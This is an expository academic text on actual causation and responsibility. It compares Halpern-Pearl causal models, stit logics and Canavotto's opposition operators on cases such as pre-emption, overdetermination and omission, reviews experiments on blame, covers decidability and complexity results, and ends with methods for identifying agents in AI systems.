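Canavotto discusses a similar case in which three people push Dan over a cliff and any two pushes would have been enough. No individual is responsible in any of the three senses, each pair is plainly responsible, and the trio is only potentially responsible. If all three pushes had been necessary, the trio would have been strongly and plainly responsible and the pairs would not. Canavotto regards the responsibility of the pairs as an intuitive middle level, but it may be less satisfactory for criminal prosecution, since no individual is responsible alone.

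The modified definition treats the three pushers the same as Paul and Ruth, although Paul could have set off his bomb alone and no pusher could have succeeded alone. A graded measure by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern does not distinguish the two cases either. An action's *degree of responsibility* is $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that action. For Paul, the only change needed is to Ruth's press, and for a pusher, it is to one of the other two pushes, so $N = 1$ and the degree is 1/2 in both cases.

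The measure distinguishes narrow results from wide ones. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, illustrate this with a committee of 11. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes must change before any one vote matters, so each supporter has degree 1/6. They also apply the measure to a siege in London, where three police marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a gun at them. The post-mortem found that any one of the three wounds could have killed him. Each marksman gets 1/3, and the barrister gets 1 because his own behaviour made the difference.

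The first marksman would pass the but-for test if the death were described in more detail, because without him the barrister would not have died in exactly that way. Lagnado and colleagues reply that the inquest wanted to know why the barrister died, and that small differences in how he died do not matter to that question.

Large votes also show why it helps to hold other people's actions at their actual values. Suppose candidate A beats B by 17 votes to 2. Under the modified definition, any eight of the 17 votes for A are together a cause, because switching them to B makes the result 9 to 10. Under the original and updated Halpern-Pearl definitions, each of the 17 votes is a cause, which seems fine. But Halpern reports Jonathan Livengood's objection that, under those definitions, the two votes for B are also causes of A's victory if there is a third candidate who gets no votes. Suppose eight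 of A's supporters had voted for the third candidate. A would then have won by 9 to 8, with 2 for B, but a B supporter who switched to the third candidate would have forced a tie. The modified definition does not allow this supposition, because those eight people actually voted for A.

### Whose rock broke the bottle

In the rock-throwing case, philosophers say that Suzy's throw *pre-empted* Billy's. Halpern and Pearl give a similar legal example. Two fires advance on a house, and the first burns it down before the second arrives. Many juries would call the first fire the actual cause, even though the house would have burned down anyway. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses pre-emption and overdetermination as its two basic kinds of test case.

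A model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle cannot distinguish Suzy from Billy. Its equation says that the bottle shatters if either of them throws, which is also the equation for Paul and Ruth's bomb. So Halpern adds variables for the hits. Let $ST$ and $BT$ be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, $SH$ and $BH$ be 1 if their rocks hit the intact bottle, and $BS$ be 1 if it shatters:

$$SH := ST, \qquad BH := BT \wedge \neg SH, \qquad BS := SH \vee BH.$$

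Both throw, so $SH = 1$ and $BH = 0$. If we freeze $BH$ at 0 and set $ST$ to 0, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If we set $BT$ to 0, Suzy's rock still hits. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) points out that we cannot remove that hit by freezing $SH$ at 0, because $SH$ was actually 1. Billy's throw is therefore not a cause, nor is it part of a larger one, since any larger cause would have to include something that already counts as a cause without his throw.

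*Causality Without Causal Models* defends freezing $BH$, which may look like a trick to get the desired answer, by pointing to a different use of the same method. Suppose that gender affects both a person's salary and their perceived reliability, and that both affect a loan decision. To find the effect of gender through salary alone, we change gender and hold perceived reliability at its actual value. Freezing $BH$ likewise isolates the path through Suzy's rock. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes the general idea as asking whether the outcome would have depended on the cause if we ignored the backup process.

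A one-step stit model has no counterpart to $BH$. Its four histories differ only in who throws and whether the bottle breaks, so deliberative stit and Sergot's definitions must treat Suzy and Billy alike. The opposing relation does not distinguish them either, although Suzy's throw interferes with Billy's. Billy's throw guarantees that the bottle breaks, so he individually sees to it, and anyone who individually sees to an outcome is plainly responsible for it, whatever opposing relation the modeller chooses.

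Adding steps gives the right answer only in some versions of the story. Suppose that Suzy throws before Billy decides. The bottle is already certain to break when he throws, so Suzy sees to the shattering and Billy does not. But suppose instead that Billy lobs his rock high into the air, and Suzy then throws hers hard and hits the bottle first. Billy's choice settled that the bottle would break, so in stit logic he alone sees to the shattering, although his rock never touched the bottle. In stit logic, the agent who sees to an outcome is the one whose choice settled it, even if the effects of another agent's choice arrived first.

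We can also add steps for the arrival of the rocks and make the outcome more specific. Suppose both throw at once, and Suzy's rock would arrive after one second and Billy's after two. Then only Suzy sees to it that the bottle is broken after one second, but both see to it that the bottle is broken after two seconds, since either throw would have been enough. A causal model with a variable for each second does better, as long as it also records the hits. We can then hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit and conclude that only Suzy's throw caused the bottle to be broken after two seconds. Halpern notes that indexing the variables by time changes nothing essential in the analysis.

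In logics of action, the order of events can play a similar role. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) repairs the but-for test by replacing both the cause and any later actions it pre-empted with actions that do nothing. If we remove both Suzy's hit and the later arrival of Billy's rock, the bottle survives. But we must already know which later actions were pre-empted. The paper uses the test to check its definition of a cause, not to replace it.

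Extra variables also create a problem of their own. Suppose an engineer flips a switch so that a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. Few people would say that flipping the switch caused the arrival. But let $F$ be 1 if the engineer flips the switch, $RT$ and $LT$ record which track the train takes, and $A$ record its arrival:

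$$RT := F, \qquad LT := \neg F, \qquad A := RT \vee LT.$$

If we freeze $LT$ at its actual value of 0 and set $F$ to 0, the train takes neither track and never arrives, so the flip is a cause in this model. It is not a cause if the model uses a single variable for the track.

The equations are essentially the same as in the earlier bomb example, where Ruth presses only if Paul does not, and where it seemed right to call Paul's pressing a cause. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) discusses this contrast between early pre-emption and a "simple switch". It criticises two authors for defending their later definitions with judgments about such cases that conflict with those they used to defend their earlier definitions. It also suggests that a theory of causation may need a firmer basis than intuitions about examples.

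Halpern answers that we should discount the alternative in which the switch points left and the train still does not go left, because it is abnormal. But the alternative that makes Suzy's throw a cause seems similarly abnormal, since in it she does not throw and Billy's perfectly aimed rock still misses. The original definition could avoid this alternative by supposing that Billy had not thrown either, but the modified definition cannot, because he did throw.

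### Standing by

Beth is a contributor to Dan's death, a but-for cause of it, and a cause of it under the modified definition. But she does not see to it that Dan dies, and under Canavotto's operators she does not bring his death about either. Both verdicts have some merit.

One reason to call her a cause is that Dan would have lived if she had knocked Alice's arm. We also often explain events by what somebody failed to do, as when we say a plant died because nobody watered it. A causal model has no special category for omissions, so standing still and knocking Alice's arm are two values of the same variable.

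Some philosophers object that a cause must be physically connected to its effect, and nothing passed from Beth to Dan. Another worry is that too many omissions would count as causes. If a hundred people in the crowd could each have knocked Alice's arm, each of them is a but-for cause of Dan's death, just as Alice is. Halpern and Pearl mention a related worry about background conditions. If the lightning caused the forest fire, then perhaps the oxygen in the air did too, and even the Big Bang.

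One response is to accept that "cause" covers two relations. An action *produces* an outcome if a process leads from one to the other, and the outcome *depends* on the action if it would not have happened without the action. Suzy's throw produced the shattering without the shattering depending on it, while Dan's death depended on Beth's standing still even though her standing still produced nothing. According to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens have rebuilt the definition of actual causation from these two notions.

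Another response, taken from the law, is to consider whether the person had a duty to act. Canavotto notes that Anglo-American criminal law punishes a failure to act only if the defendant had a duty of care or a duty to neutralise a danger of their own making. A police officer on duty has such a duty, but a bystander does not. Canavotto's operators give the same result as the law for the bystander but not for the officer. If Beth is a police officer, her options, their outcomes and the list of oppositions stay the same, so she is still not responsible for the death. Canavotto separates causal responsibility from liability, which also depends on factors such as intentions and beliefs. But if the officer is not even causally responsible, it is hard to see how a court could convict her for the death.

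### What people judge

In *A Semantics for Causing, Enabling, and Preventing Verbs Using Structural Causal Models*, Cao, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested how people use nine English verbs: "cause", "get" and "make"; "enable", "let" and "allow"; and "prevent", "stop" and "block". They recruited 80 native English speakers in the United States and excluded eight who failed attention checks. Each participant watched seven short videos of a farmer in a hallway with an apple at one end and a banana at the other. A rock might block the way to the apple, and a wizard could place it, remove it or do nothing. Participants then judged whether sentences such as "The absence of the rock allowed the farmer to reach the apple" were accurate.

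The researchers used a causal model to define a core meaning for each group of verbs. An event *enables* an agent to bring about an outcome if it gives the agent the ability to do so. The agent has this ability when some sequence of the agent's actions would lead to the outcome and another would not. An event *prevents* the agent from bringing about the outcome if it takes that ability away, and *causes* the agent to bring it about if it leads to the outcome entirely through the agent's actions.

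Almost nobody accepted a verb when its core meaning did not apply, and many people, though not all, accepted it when the meaning did apply. A significant share accepted enabling verbs even when the farmer never reached the apple, and preventing verbs even when the farmer wanted the banana anyway. People also accepted sentences about the rock's absence in scenes where the wizard did nothing, which the researchers count as support for omissions as causes. This is only indirect evidence about Beth, because those sentences were about an absent rock rather than a person who could have helped, and none mentioned the wizard's failure to act.

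The definitions give an appealing description of what Beth did. Her standing still did not cause Alice to kill Dan, since Alice would have fired anyway, but it enabled Alice to kill him, since Alice could not have done so if Beth had knocked her arm. Unfortunately, the definitions again treat the two women symmetrically, because they also imply that Alice's shooting enabled Beth to bring about Dan's death, which Beth could not have done if Alice had held her fire.

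*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) reports experiments on redundant causes. Participants read about a team of four players, A to D, who each succeed or fail at a task. The team wins if C and D both succeed and at least one of A and B does. In the first experiment, 83 education students in Jerusalem rated each player's blame for a loss on a seven-point scale. In the second, 61 psychology students in London used a scale from 0 to 10. We can apply the definitions to these experiments if we treat each player's success or failure as a choice. The table covers player A, who always fails.

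| Who succeeded | A is a contributor to the loss | Modified Halpern-Pearl | Degree of responsibility | Mean blame, first experiment | Mean blame, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | yes | part of a cause | 1/3 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| B | no | not even part of one | 1/4 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| C | yes | part of a cause | 1/2 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
| C and D | yes | cause | 1 | not tested | 6.95 |

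Three players fail in both the second and the third rows, but people blamed A much less when B succeeded, so the number of failures does not explain these results. B's success made A's unnecessary, and people took this into account. All the definitions in the table pick out the row with the least blame. Sergot's definition makes A a bystander in that row, but the participants still blamed A a good deal, perhaps simply for failing. The degree of responsibility also predicts more blame when C succeeds than when nobody does, but neither experiment found a significant difference.

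When everyone failed, both groups of students blamed C and D more than A and B, although all four players have degree 1/3. Deliberative stit separates them because C's failure and D's failure each guaranteed the loss, while A's did not, since B might have succeeded. Zultan and colleagues explain the difference by counting the ways a player could have become decisive. A could have become decisive in one way, if both C and D had succeeded. C could have become decisive in two ways, if D and either A or B had succeeded. Their results fit either explanation, but deliberative stit fails in the last row, where A received the most blame without seeing to the loss.

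Lagnado and colleagues came closer to directly testing guaranteeing an outcome against making a difference to it. They asked 40 people, recruited online, how critical player A was to teams with different rules and then how responsible A was for the teams' results. Two rules are especially useful here, one requiring every player to succeed for the team to win and the other requiring at least one success. The last column of the table compares the two rules for the same result.

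| Result | Rule for winning | A alone guaranteed the result | A made the difference | A's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone succeeded, team won | everyone must succeed | no | yes | higher |
| Everyone succeeded, team won | one success is enough | yes | no | lower |
| Everyone failed, team lost | everyone must succeed | yes | no | higher |
| Everyone failed, team lost | one success is enough | no | yes | lower |

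The judgments match the but-for test for wins and deliberative stit for losses, so neither test predicts both. The degree of responsibility doesn't either, because it agrees with the but-for test about which player in each pair is more responsible. In both of the higher rows, the team needed A's success. Lagnado and colleagues call this *criticality*, meaning how important a player seems before anyone has acted. A simple rule predicted the criticality ratings with a correlation of 0.97. It gives full criticality to a player whose success is necessary and divides it equally among players who can replace one another.

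Under a fixed rule, which kept criticality constant, people still held A more responsible when A's performance decided the result than when it did not. The procedure may have exaggerated the role of criticality, because participants rated it first and so had it in mind when they judged responsibility. The first of the two blame experiments did not have this problem, and people there also blamed the indispensable players more. *Making a positive difference* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan, 2023) reports that judgments of criticality are closely linked to thoughts about responsibility.

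Criticality also applies to omissions. If several people see an attack and any one of them could have stopped it, each made a difference by doing nothing, so each has degree 1 however many there are. Yet people feel less responsible when others could also have helped. Dividing criticality among the bystanders accounts for this, and it would make each of the hundred people in the crowd count for much less than Alice.

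### An experiment that would separate the theories

None of these researchers set out to test an operator that combines stit with causation. One could do so with two versions of a scene. Two workers, Left and Right, must each press a red or a blue button at the same moment, so neither merely stands by. In both versions, a glass breaks only if Left presses red and Right presses blue, and they do.

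| | Left's red | Left's blue | Right's red | Right's blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | releases a ball towards the glass | does nothing | raises a barrier | does nothing |
| Second version | does nothing | raises a barrier | does nothing | releases a ball towards the glass |

In both versions, deliberative stit implies that neither worker sees to the breakage. Sergot's definitions make both workers contributors, and both are causes under the but-for test and the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. Only Canavotto's operators predict a reversal, with Left responsible in the first version and Right in the second. One group of participants should say which presses interfere with which, and a different group should judge responsibility, so that the list of oppositions doesn't just reflect the verdicts.

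The experimenters could then tell half the participants that the worker with the barrier is paid to protect the glass. This will probably matter, because psychologists have found that moral norms influence judgments about causes. None of the definitions in the first table predicts this effect.

A third scene would test pre-emption. Each worker releases a ball that would break the glass on its own, and one ball arrives first. Some participants see the balls arrive, while others see only the buttons and the broken glass. The stit operators treat the workers alike for both groups. The modified definition distinguishes the workers if the model includes the hits, which only the first group can see. The experimenters should ask separately who broke the glass and who made sure that it would break. People may well answer that only one worker broke it but that both made sure it would break. The modified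 definition would then fit their use of "broke", and deliberative stit would fit their use of "made sure".

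## Proofs, computability and machine checks

Experiments can show whether a definition matches what people say. Logicians also test definitions by working out what follows from them. How much of this work a computer can do depends on the question. To find out whether Alice sees to Dan's death, a program only has to evaluate one formula in one model, by checking the two squares in her row of the table. To find out whether a principle holds in every model, it has to find either a proof that it does or a *countermodel*, a single model in which the principle is false.

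Take the principle that no agent can rule out what another agent is able to guarantee. For two different agents $i$ and $j$,

$$\Diamond[j]\varphi \rightarrow \neg\Diamond[i]\neg\varphi .$$

The proof is the earlier argument that Alice cannot have a choice that guarantees Dan's death while Beth has one that guarantees his survival, because by independence some history would contain both choices.

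If we drop independence, the example of the man on the high building is a countermodel, because he can guarantee that he lives and the observer, by screaming, can guarantee that the man dies.

### What a program can decide about individuals

Xu found axioms for stit logic with operators for individual agents and no operators for time. The operators $\Box$ and $[i]$ each obey S5, a standard logic of necessity in which whatever is necessary is true and whatever is possible is necessarily possible. The other two axioms are that every agent's choice guarantees whatever is settled and that agents are independent. Xu proved that these axioms are *sound* and *complete*, meaning that one can derive from them exactly the principles that hold in every stit model.

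Balbiani and colleagues showed that $\Box$ need not be a primitive operator when there are two or more agents. One agent can guarantee that another guarantees $\varphi$ only if $\varphi$ is already settled, so $\Box\varphi$ can be defined as $[1][0]\varphi$, where 0 and 1 are any two agents.

A logic is *decidable* if some program can determine in finite time, for any formula, whether it holds in every model. Logicians usually ask instead whether a formula is *satisfiable*, meaning true somewhere in some model, since a formula holds everywhere exactly when its negation is not satisfiable. Individual stit is decidable because every satisfiable formula of length $n$ has a model with at most $2^n$ states, so a program can check all the models up to that size.

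Checking whether a formula is satisfiable may take a very long time. Balbiani and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for a single agent. We can easily check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. With two or more agents, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete because the smallest model may be exponentially larger than the formula, so no polynomial-time method can solve it.

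### Why groups are harder

If the language has an operator for every group and there are at least three agents, satisfiability is undecidable and no finite list of axioms is complete. Canavotto credits this result to a 2008 paper by Andreas Herzig and François Schwarzentruber. In *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013), Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber cite the same paper but put the threshold at more than three agents.

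Group stit is already undecidable with three agents. The 2008 proof translates the logic S5³ into group stit. The points of an S5³ model are triples, and each of its three operators varies one member of the triple while holding the other two fixed. If the triple represents the choices of three agents, the stit operator for any two of them likewise holds their choices fixed and varies the third agent's. Balbiani and colleagues report that Roger Maddux had already proved S5³ undecidable. With two agents, the only groups are the empty group, the two individuals and the pair, and Canavotto reports that a logic with operators for just these groups is decidable.

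Causal tests need the group operators that make the logic undecidable. Testing what Paul's choice contributed requires holding everyone else's choices fixed, which takes an operator for the group of everyone except Paul. Sergot's necessary-element and "could" operators both hold the other agents' choices fixed in this way. Restricting the language to operators for individual agents would make it decidable, but with three or more agents it could no longer express these tests.

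Limiting the number of options works better. Grossi and colleagues assume that each agent has at most $2^m$ actions and number the actions in binary, so an agent with three actions needs two digits. "The group $J$ guarantees $\varphi$" then means that $\varphi$ is true whenever the digits for $J$'s members have their actual values. This makes group stit part of a simpler logic of what is possible when certain facts are held fixed. Satisfiability in that logic is decidable, with roughly the same complexity as individual stit with several agents.

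In all the cases so far, the agents have a short list of options, so undecidability doesn't prevent us from judging these cases. It matters when we want a program to decide whether a general principle about groups holds however many options the agents have. The program could still confirm every principle that holds by translating stit logic without time into first-order logic and searching through all possible proofs. But if a principle failed, the search might never end.

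Sergot's definitions are also easier to check than they look. Strict stit requires that no smaller subgroup guarantees the outcome. Adding members never weakens a guarantee, so for a group of 20 it is enough to check the 20 subgroups that leave out one member, rather than more than a million. Finding all the contributors may require considering every group, but if each agent has at least two options, there are no more groups than cells in the table of choices, so most of the computation comes from the table itself.

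### Axioms for opposition

Canavotto proved a completeness theorem for the logic with opposing. The logic's axioms include S5 for $\Box$ and rules for "next". Others require that each agent performs exactly one type of action at a time and that the list of oppositions never changes. The remaining axioms express the conditions on choices and opposition given earlier.

In the proof, Canavotto first shows that every consistent formula is true in a simpler kind of model, made of states and relations between them, and then turns that model into a branching tree where the formula is still true.

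The theorem makes an earlier objection more precise. The entry that lists Alice's holding fire as opposing Beth's standing still is absurd, but it is consistent with all the axioms. Since the axioms are complete, no proof within the logic can refute it. A program can work out who is responsible from a list of oppositions, but the evidence for that list has to come from elsewhere.

The logic is also decidable, although completeness alone does not show this. The language has an operator for "next" but none for "always" or "until", so a formula with at most $d$ nested uses of "next" depends only on the next $d$ steps. The formula mentions finitely many propositions, and the logic fixes a finite set of agents and a finite set of action types. Only finitely many trees and lists of oppositions therefore differ in ways that could affect the formula, and a program could try them all. Such a program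 would be slow, since the number of trees grows extremely fast with $d$. The argument works even though group stit is undecidable, because the fixed set of action types limits every agent's options.

### The cost of finding a cause

The but-for test for one action in a causal model takes little computation, because we solve the equations only once for each alternative action and check the outcome. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition takes more, because we may hold any set of other variables fixed at their actual values, and $n$ variables have $2^n$ subsets.

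Halpern proved that deciding whether a single variable's value is a cause is NP-complete under this definition. A master switch $X$ that controls $n$ lamps, with the equation $L_i := X$ for each lamp, illustrates why this is so hard. The switch is off, so all the lamps are off. If we turn it on while freezing some of the lamps, those stay off and the rest light up, so we can produce any pattern of lit and unlit lamps by choosing which ones to freeze.

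Let $\psi$ be any formula about the lamps, and let $\varphi$ be the statement that the switch is off or $\psi$ is false. Since the switch is off, $\varphi$ is true. The switch's being off is a cause of $\varphi$ exactly when some pattern of lamps makes $\psi$ true. Deciding whether such a pattern exists is the original NP-complete problem, so a fast way of finding causes would also solve that problem quickly.

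If the candidate cause is a conjunction, such as Paul's pressing and Ruth's pressing together, we must also show that no part of it is a cause. To do this, we have to rule out every way of freezing variables, rather than find one that works. Halpern showed that the general problem is complete for D^p, the class of problems that combine one task of each kind. Both earlier versions of the definition are harder to check, and Halpern lists this among the advantages of the modified version.

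### Feedback and time

Halpern's models, and the games that Kerkhove and colleagues build from them, do not allow feedback. Yet agents often react to each other repeatedly. Suppose that the two people at the narrow doorway each set off if the other is holding back, and hold back if the other is setting off. With $L_1$ and $L_2$ for setting off, the equations are

$$L_1 := \neg L_2, \qquad L_2 := \neg L_1 .$$

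They have two solutions, one for each person going first, and nothing in the equations favours either.

Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models*, avoid this problem by having each equation take one time step. The values at step $t$ come from the values at step $t-1$, so a starting state and a sequence of values for the exogenous variables determine everything that follows. If both people start by holding back, both set off at the next step, then both hold back again, and they alternate like this forever.

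Interventions now have dates. If the second person holds back at step 1 instead of setting off, the first person is already on the way, and the second keeps holding back from then on. So at step 1 the formula

$$[L_2(1) \leftarrow 0]\,\mathsf{G}(L_1 = 1 \wedge L_2 = 0)$$

is true, where $\mathsf{G}$ means "from now on". The intervention lasts one step and its effect is permanent.

Gladyshev and colleagues give the example of a medicine that works only if the patient takes it two days in a row. Their recovery variable can be 0, ½ or 1, and depends on its own previous value as well as on the treatment. One dose moves it from 0 to ½, and a second dose the next day moves it to 1, where it stays. Without this feedback, the equations would need some other way to record that the patient had already recovered.

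They also define when a coarse model and a fine one agree. Suppose a step lasts a minute in the coarse model and a second in the fine one. The models agree if their shared variables have the same values at step $i$ of the coarse model and step $60i$ of the fine one, whatever interventions we make on those variables at corresponding times. This definition could help with Sergot's worry about treating successive actions as simultaneous, because it specifies what a coarser model must preserve. It does not cover interventions between the coarse model's steps, when one driver at the busy junction might react to the other.

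Checking a formula in one of these models takes polynomial time if the exogenous values eventually repeat in a cycle. The algorithm runs the model until it also starts to repeat, then checks the formula on the resulting loop. This result can't be compared directly with the worse one for actual causes, because Gladyshev and colleagues measure the input differently. They write out each equation as a table with a row for every combination of values of all the variables, so 20 two-valued variables need more than a million rows per equation. When the input is measured this way, checking for causes under the modified definition also takes polynomial time, because there are no more sets of variables to freeze than rows in a table.

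### A theorem prover and a twitching finger

A program can decide what follows from a formula without settling whether it is the right formula. Hermans (2013) ran into this difficulty in *Deviant Causal Chains in XSTIT Logic*, a Utrecht thesis about cases where an intended outcome comes about in the wrong way. Suppose Alice intends to shoot Dan, and the thought makes her so nervous that her finger twitches and fires the gun. Her intention caused the shot, but she did not shoot him intentionally. Philosophers use such cases to argue against the theory that an event is an action if and only if the agent's beliefs and desires both cause it and give a reason for it.

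XSTIT is a version of stit logic in which a choice takes effect at the next moment. Hermans used the theorem prover SPASS to investigate XSTIT's logical properties and concluded that XSTIT cannot represent deviant causal chains within a single step. Representing them in several steps seemed possible but did not capture the essence of the examples. Hermans left open whether any stit logic can represent causal relations.

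Both results fit the earlier problems. A single-step model has nothing between Alice's choice and the shot, so it cannot represent the twitch. A tree with more steps can show that she became nervous before the gun went off, but it could show the same order of events if she had been nervous and then calmly pulled the trigger.

Equations can represent the difference. Let $I$ stand for her intention, $N$ for her nervous twitch, $Q$ for a deliberate squeeze and $F$ for the shot, with $N := I \wedge U_N$ and $F := N \vee Q$. In the deviant case $N$ is 1 and $Q$ is 0, so the intention causes the shot through the twitch, and setting $N$ to 0 prevents the shot. The equations do not give a reason for calling this the wrong route.

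### Searching for proofs

*Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) gives a procedure that searches for a proof of a given formula and returns a countermodel if there is none. The proof or countermodel shows the user why the formula is or is not valid. The procedure covers stit logic for individual agents, with or without a limit on the number of choices, and can include an operator for what each agent ought to see to.

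Lyon and van Berkel's method works backwards from the formula, using labels for possible states to try to describe a state where the formula is false. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the failed attempts make up a proof, and if one succeeds, the labels provide a countermodel. The search can keep adding states that repeat earlier ones, so they check for loops. They argue that earlier procedures without such a check may fail to stop.

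One proposed use of the procedure is to find out what an agent's duties are, whether a particular choice complies with them, and whether the agent can fulfil all of them at once. If Beth is a police officer, for example, we can add that she ought to see to it that she knocks Alice's arm. The procedure could then show that standing still violates her duty. This captures a difference between an officer and a bystander that Canavotto's operators do not capture, but it does not determine whether Beth caused the death.

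*A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding 2025) combines stit and duties with operators for "next" and "until", to express duties that extend over time. One of its examples is a borrower who must pay interest every year until the loan is repaid. An *interpreted system* is a set of histories that share a clock, each passing through a sequence of states. At any stage, the histories still possible are those whose earlier states match the actual ones, and the agents' choices divide these histories into cells as usual.

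The logic can also express the power to create duties. For example, a seller who has an offer for a phone can see to it that, at the next step, the seller ought to hand over the phone and the buyer ought to pay. Rong and Ding prove that their axioms are complete and that the logic is decidable. They merge states that agree on all the formulas relevant to the question, which leaves a finite model to check.

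The only group operator in this logic is for all the agents together. With two agents, the logic can still express what either could have changed, because holding everyone else's choice fixed means fixing only one agent's choice. With three agents, this requires an operator for pairs, which the logic lacks.

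## Which parts of an AI system act, and with what intention

Every model so far came with a list of agents and their options. In the car example, Kerkhove and colleagues chose to treat the driver, the obstacle detector and the driving assistant as agents, and the obstacle as part of the environment. But the detector and the assistant are devices that follow fixed rules, so one could object that neither acts. For an AI system, the modeller has to justify which components are agents and what each could have done instead.

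### What a choice is for a program

Some programs produce output that depends only on their input and a random seed, a number that determines all their random draws. Once the input and the seed are settled, such a program can produce only one output. On a stit tree it then has a single choice cell containing every history still possible. Its choice guarantees only what is already settled, so $[i\ \mathsf{dstit}]\varphi$ is false for every $\varphi$, and the program never sees to anything.

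Leaving the seed open doesn't help much. Suppose an assistant brakes if its seed is even and keeps driving if it is odd, and nothing has settled the seed yet. The tree has branches for both outputs, but the modeller must decide what they represent. If they are the assistant's choices, it sees to it that the car brakes. If they are the results of a chance event, like rain, the assistant still has only one cell. It would also be odd if we could turn a device into an agent by adding a coin toss.

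The independence of agents doesn't settle the matter either, because an agent with a single cell meets this condition trivially. Broersen and Meyer (2014), in *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic*, read the condition as expressing freedom of choice, which they distinguish from freedom of will and freedom of action.

A causal model includes alternatives even when everything in it is determined. The car's context makes the assistant brake, but we can still intervene to set $DA$ to 1 and work out what would have followed. In a 2023 post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues represent an agent's options as the possible values of a variable, and do not require the decision to be free from causal influence. The decision need not be random either. In the causal models of *The Reasons that Agents Act*, a policy is a deterministic rule, and an agent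 that acts at random has a private random seed among its inputs.

The games that Kerkhove and colleagues build from causal models turn these alternatives into branches. The branch on which the assistant keeps driving after a signal represents what would happen if somebody overrode the program's output, not something the program might do. If we read the tree this way, a deterministic program can see to an outcome, but we give up the original reason for using a tree, which was that the future is open.

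Interventions are also too generous to identify agents, because we can set the obstacle's variable as easily as the assistant's.

### Finding agents by experiment

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that a system is an agent if it would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider.

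Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go right or left, which the variable $D$ records. The floor is icy, so its new position $X$ matches its choice only with probability $p = 0.75$, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not. If it goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

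$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7 .$$

| $p$ | $q$ | Chance of cheese if it goes right | If it goes left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |

A mouse that knows about these changes will adapt to them. To represent this, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a *mechanism variable*, which determines how that variable depends on the others. $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's decision rule, $\tilde{X}$ fixes $p$ and $\tilde{U}$ fixes $q$. The mouse can learn about a change to a mechanism over many rounds because the change lasts, but a change to an ordinary variable, such as a single push to the left, comes after the mouse has settled on its rule.

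The procedure for finding agents has four steps:

1. Hold all variables except two fixed, change one of the two and see whether the other responds. Do this for every pair. The mouse's rule $\tilde{D}$ responds to both $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{U}$.
2. Check whether each response survives when the variable in question no longer affects anything else. $U$ affects nothing anyway, so the mouse still responds to $\tilde{U}$. But if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops responding to $\tilde{X}$.
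3. Check whether the response disappears when the mouse's own choice no longer affects anything. If its choice has no effect on its position, the mouse has no reason to adapt to where the cheese is.
4. When a response passes both checks, label the responding variable a decision and the other a utility, meaning something the agent values for its own sake. Here $D$ is a decision and $U$ is a utility, while $X$ matters to the mouse only as a means. Decisions and utilities that are linked in this way belong to the same agent.

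Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to exactly one agent and contains at least one of each.
- After every change to a mechanism, agents choose the rules that are best for their utilities.
- An agent with several equally good rules breaks the tie in a fixed order.
- Only decision rules respond to other mechanisms in a way that passes the checks.
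- Experimenters can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The first assumption fails when a robot and a human share a utility, as in some designs for helpful robots, and the procedure then assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It also fails when an agent's action affects its own utility only through another agent's response to its decision rule, and the procedure then misses the first agent. Kenton and colleagues regard the other assumptions as more benign, but the second is demanding too, since few real systems respond optimally to every change.

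To apply the test to the car, suppose someone rewires it so that the assistant's "brake" command releases the brakes and its "drive" command applies them. A human driver with reversed pedals would soon learn to press the other pedal, but the assistant would go on sending "brake" after every signal, so it is not an agent. We could not have learned this from its equation, $DA := HD \wedge \neg ODS$, because a device that would revise its rule and one that never would can both have this equation.

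The answer also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If a heater starts to cool the room, an existing thermostat carries on as before, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so they do count the thermostat together with the process that created it. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding some of its outputs. The training process counts as an agent, but the trained program generally does not, because its policy no longer changes. Language models are harder to classify because they can learn some things from a prompt without further training.

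The procedure can find more than one agent in a single program. In a common design called *actor–critic*, the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor follows the critic's estimates. Here the procedure finds two agents with different utilities. If we modelled the critic as the only agent, with accurate estimates as its utility, the diagram would wrongly imply that the system has no incentive to influence the reward. If we leave the critic's estimates out of the model, there is just one agent, and it has an incentive to influence the reward.

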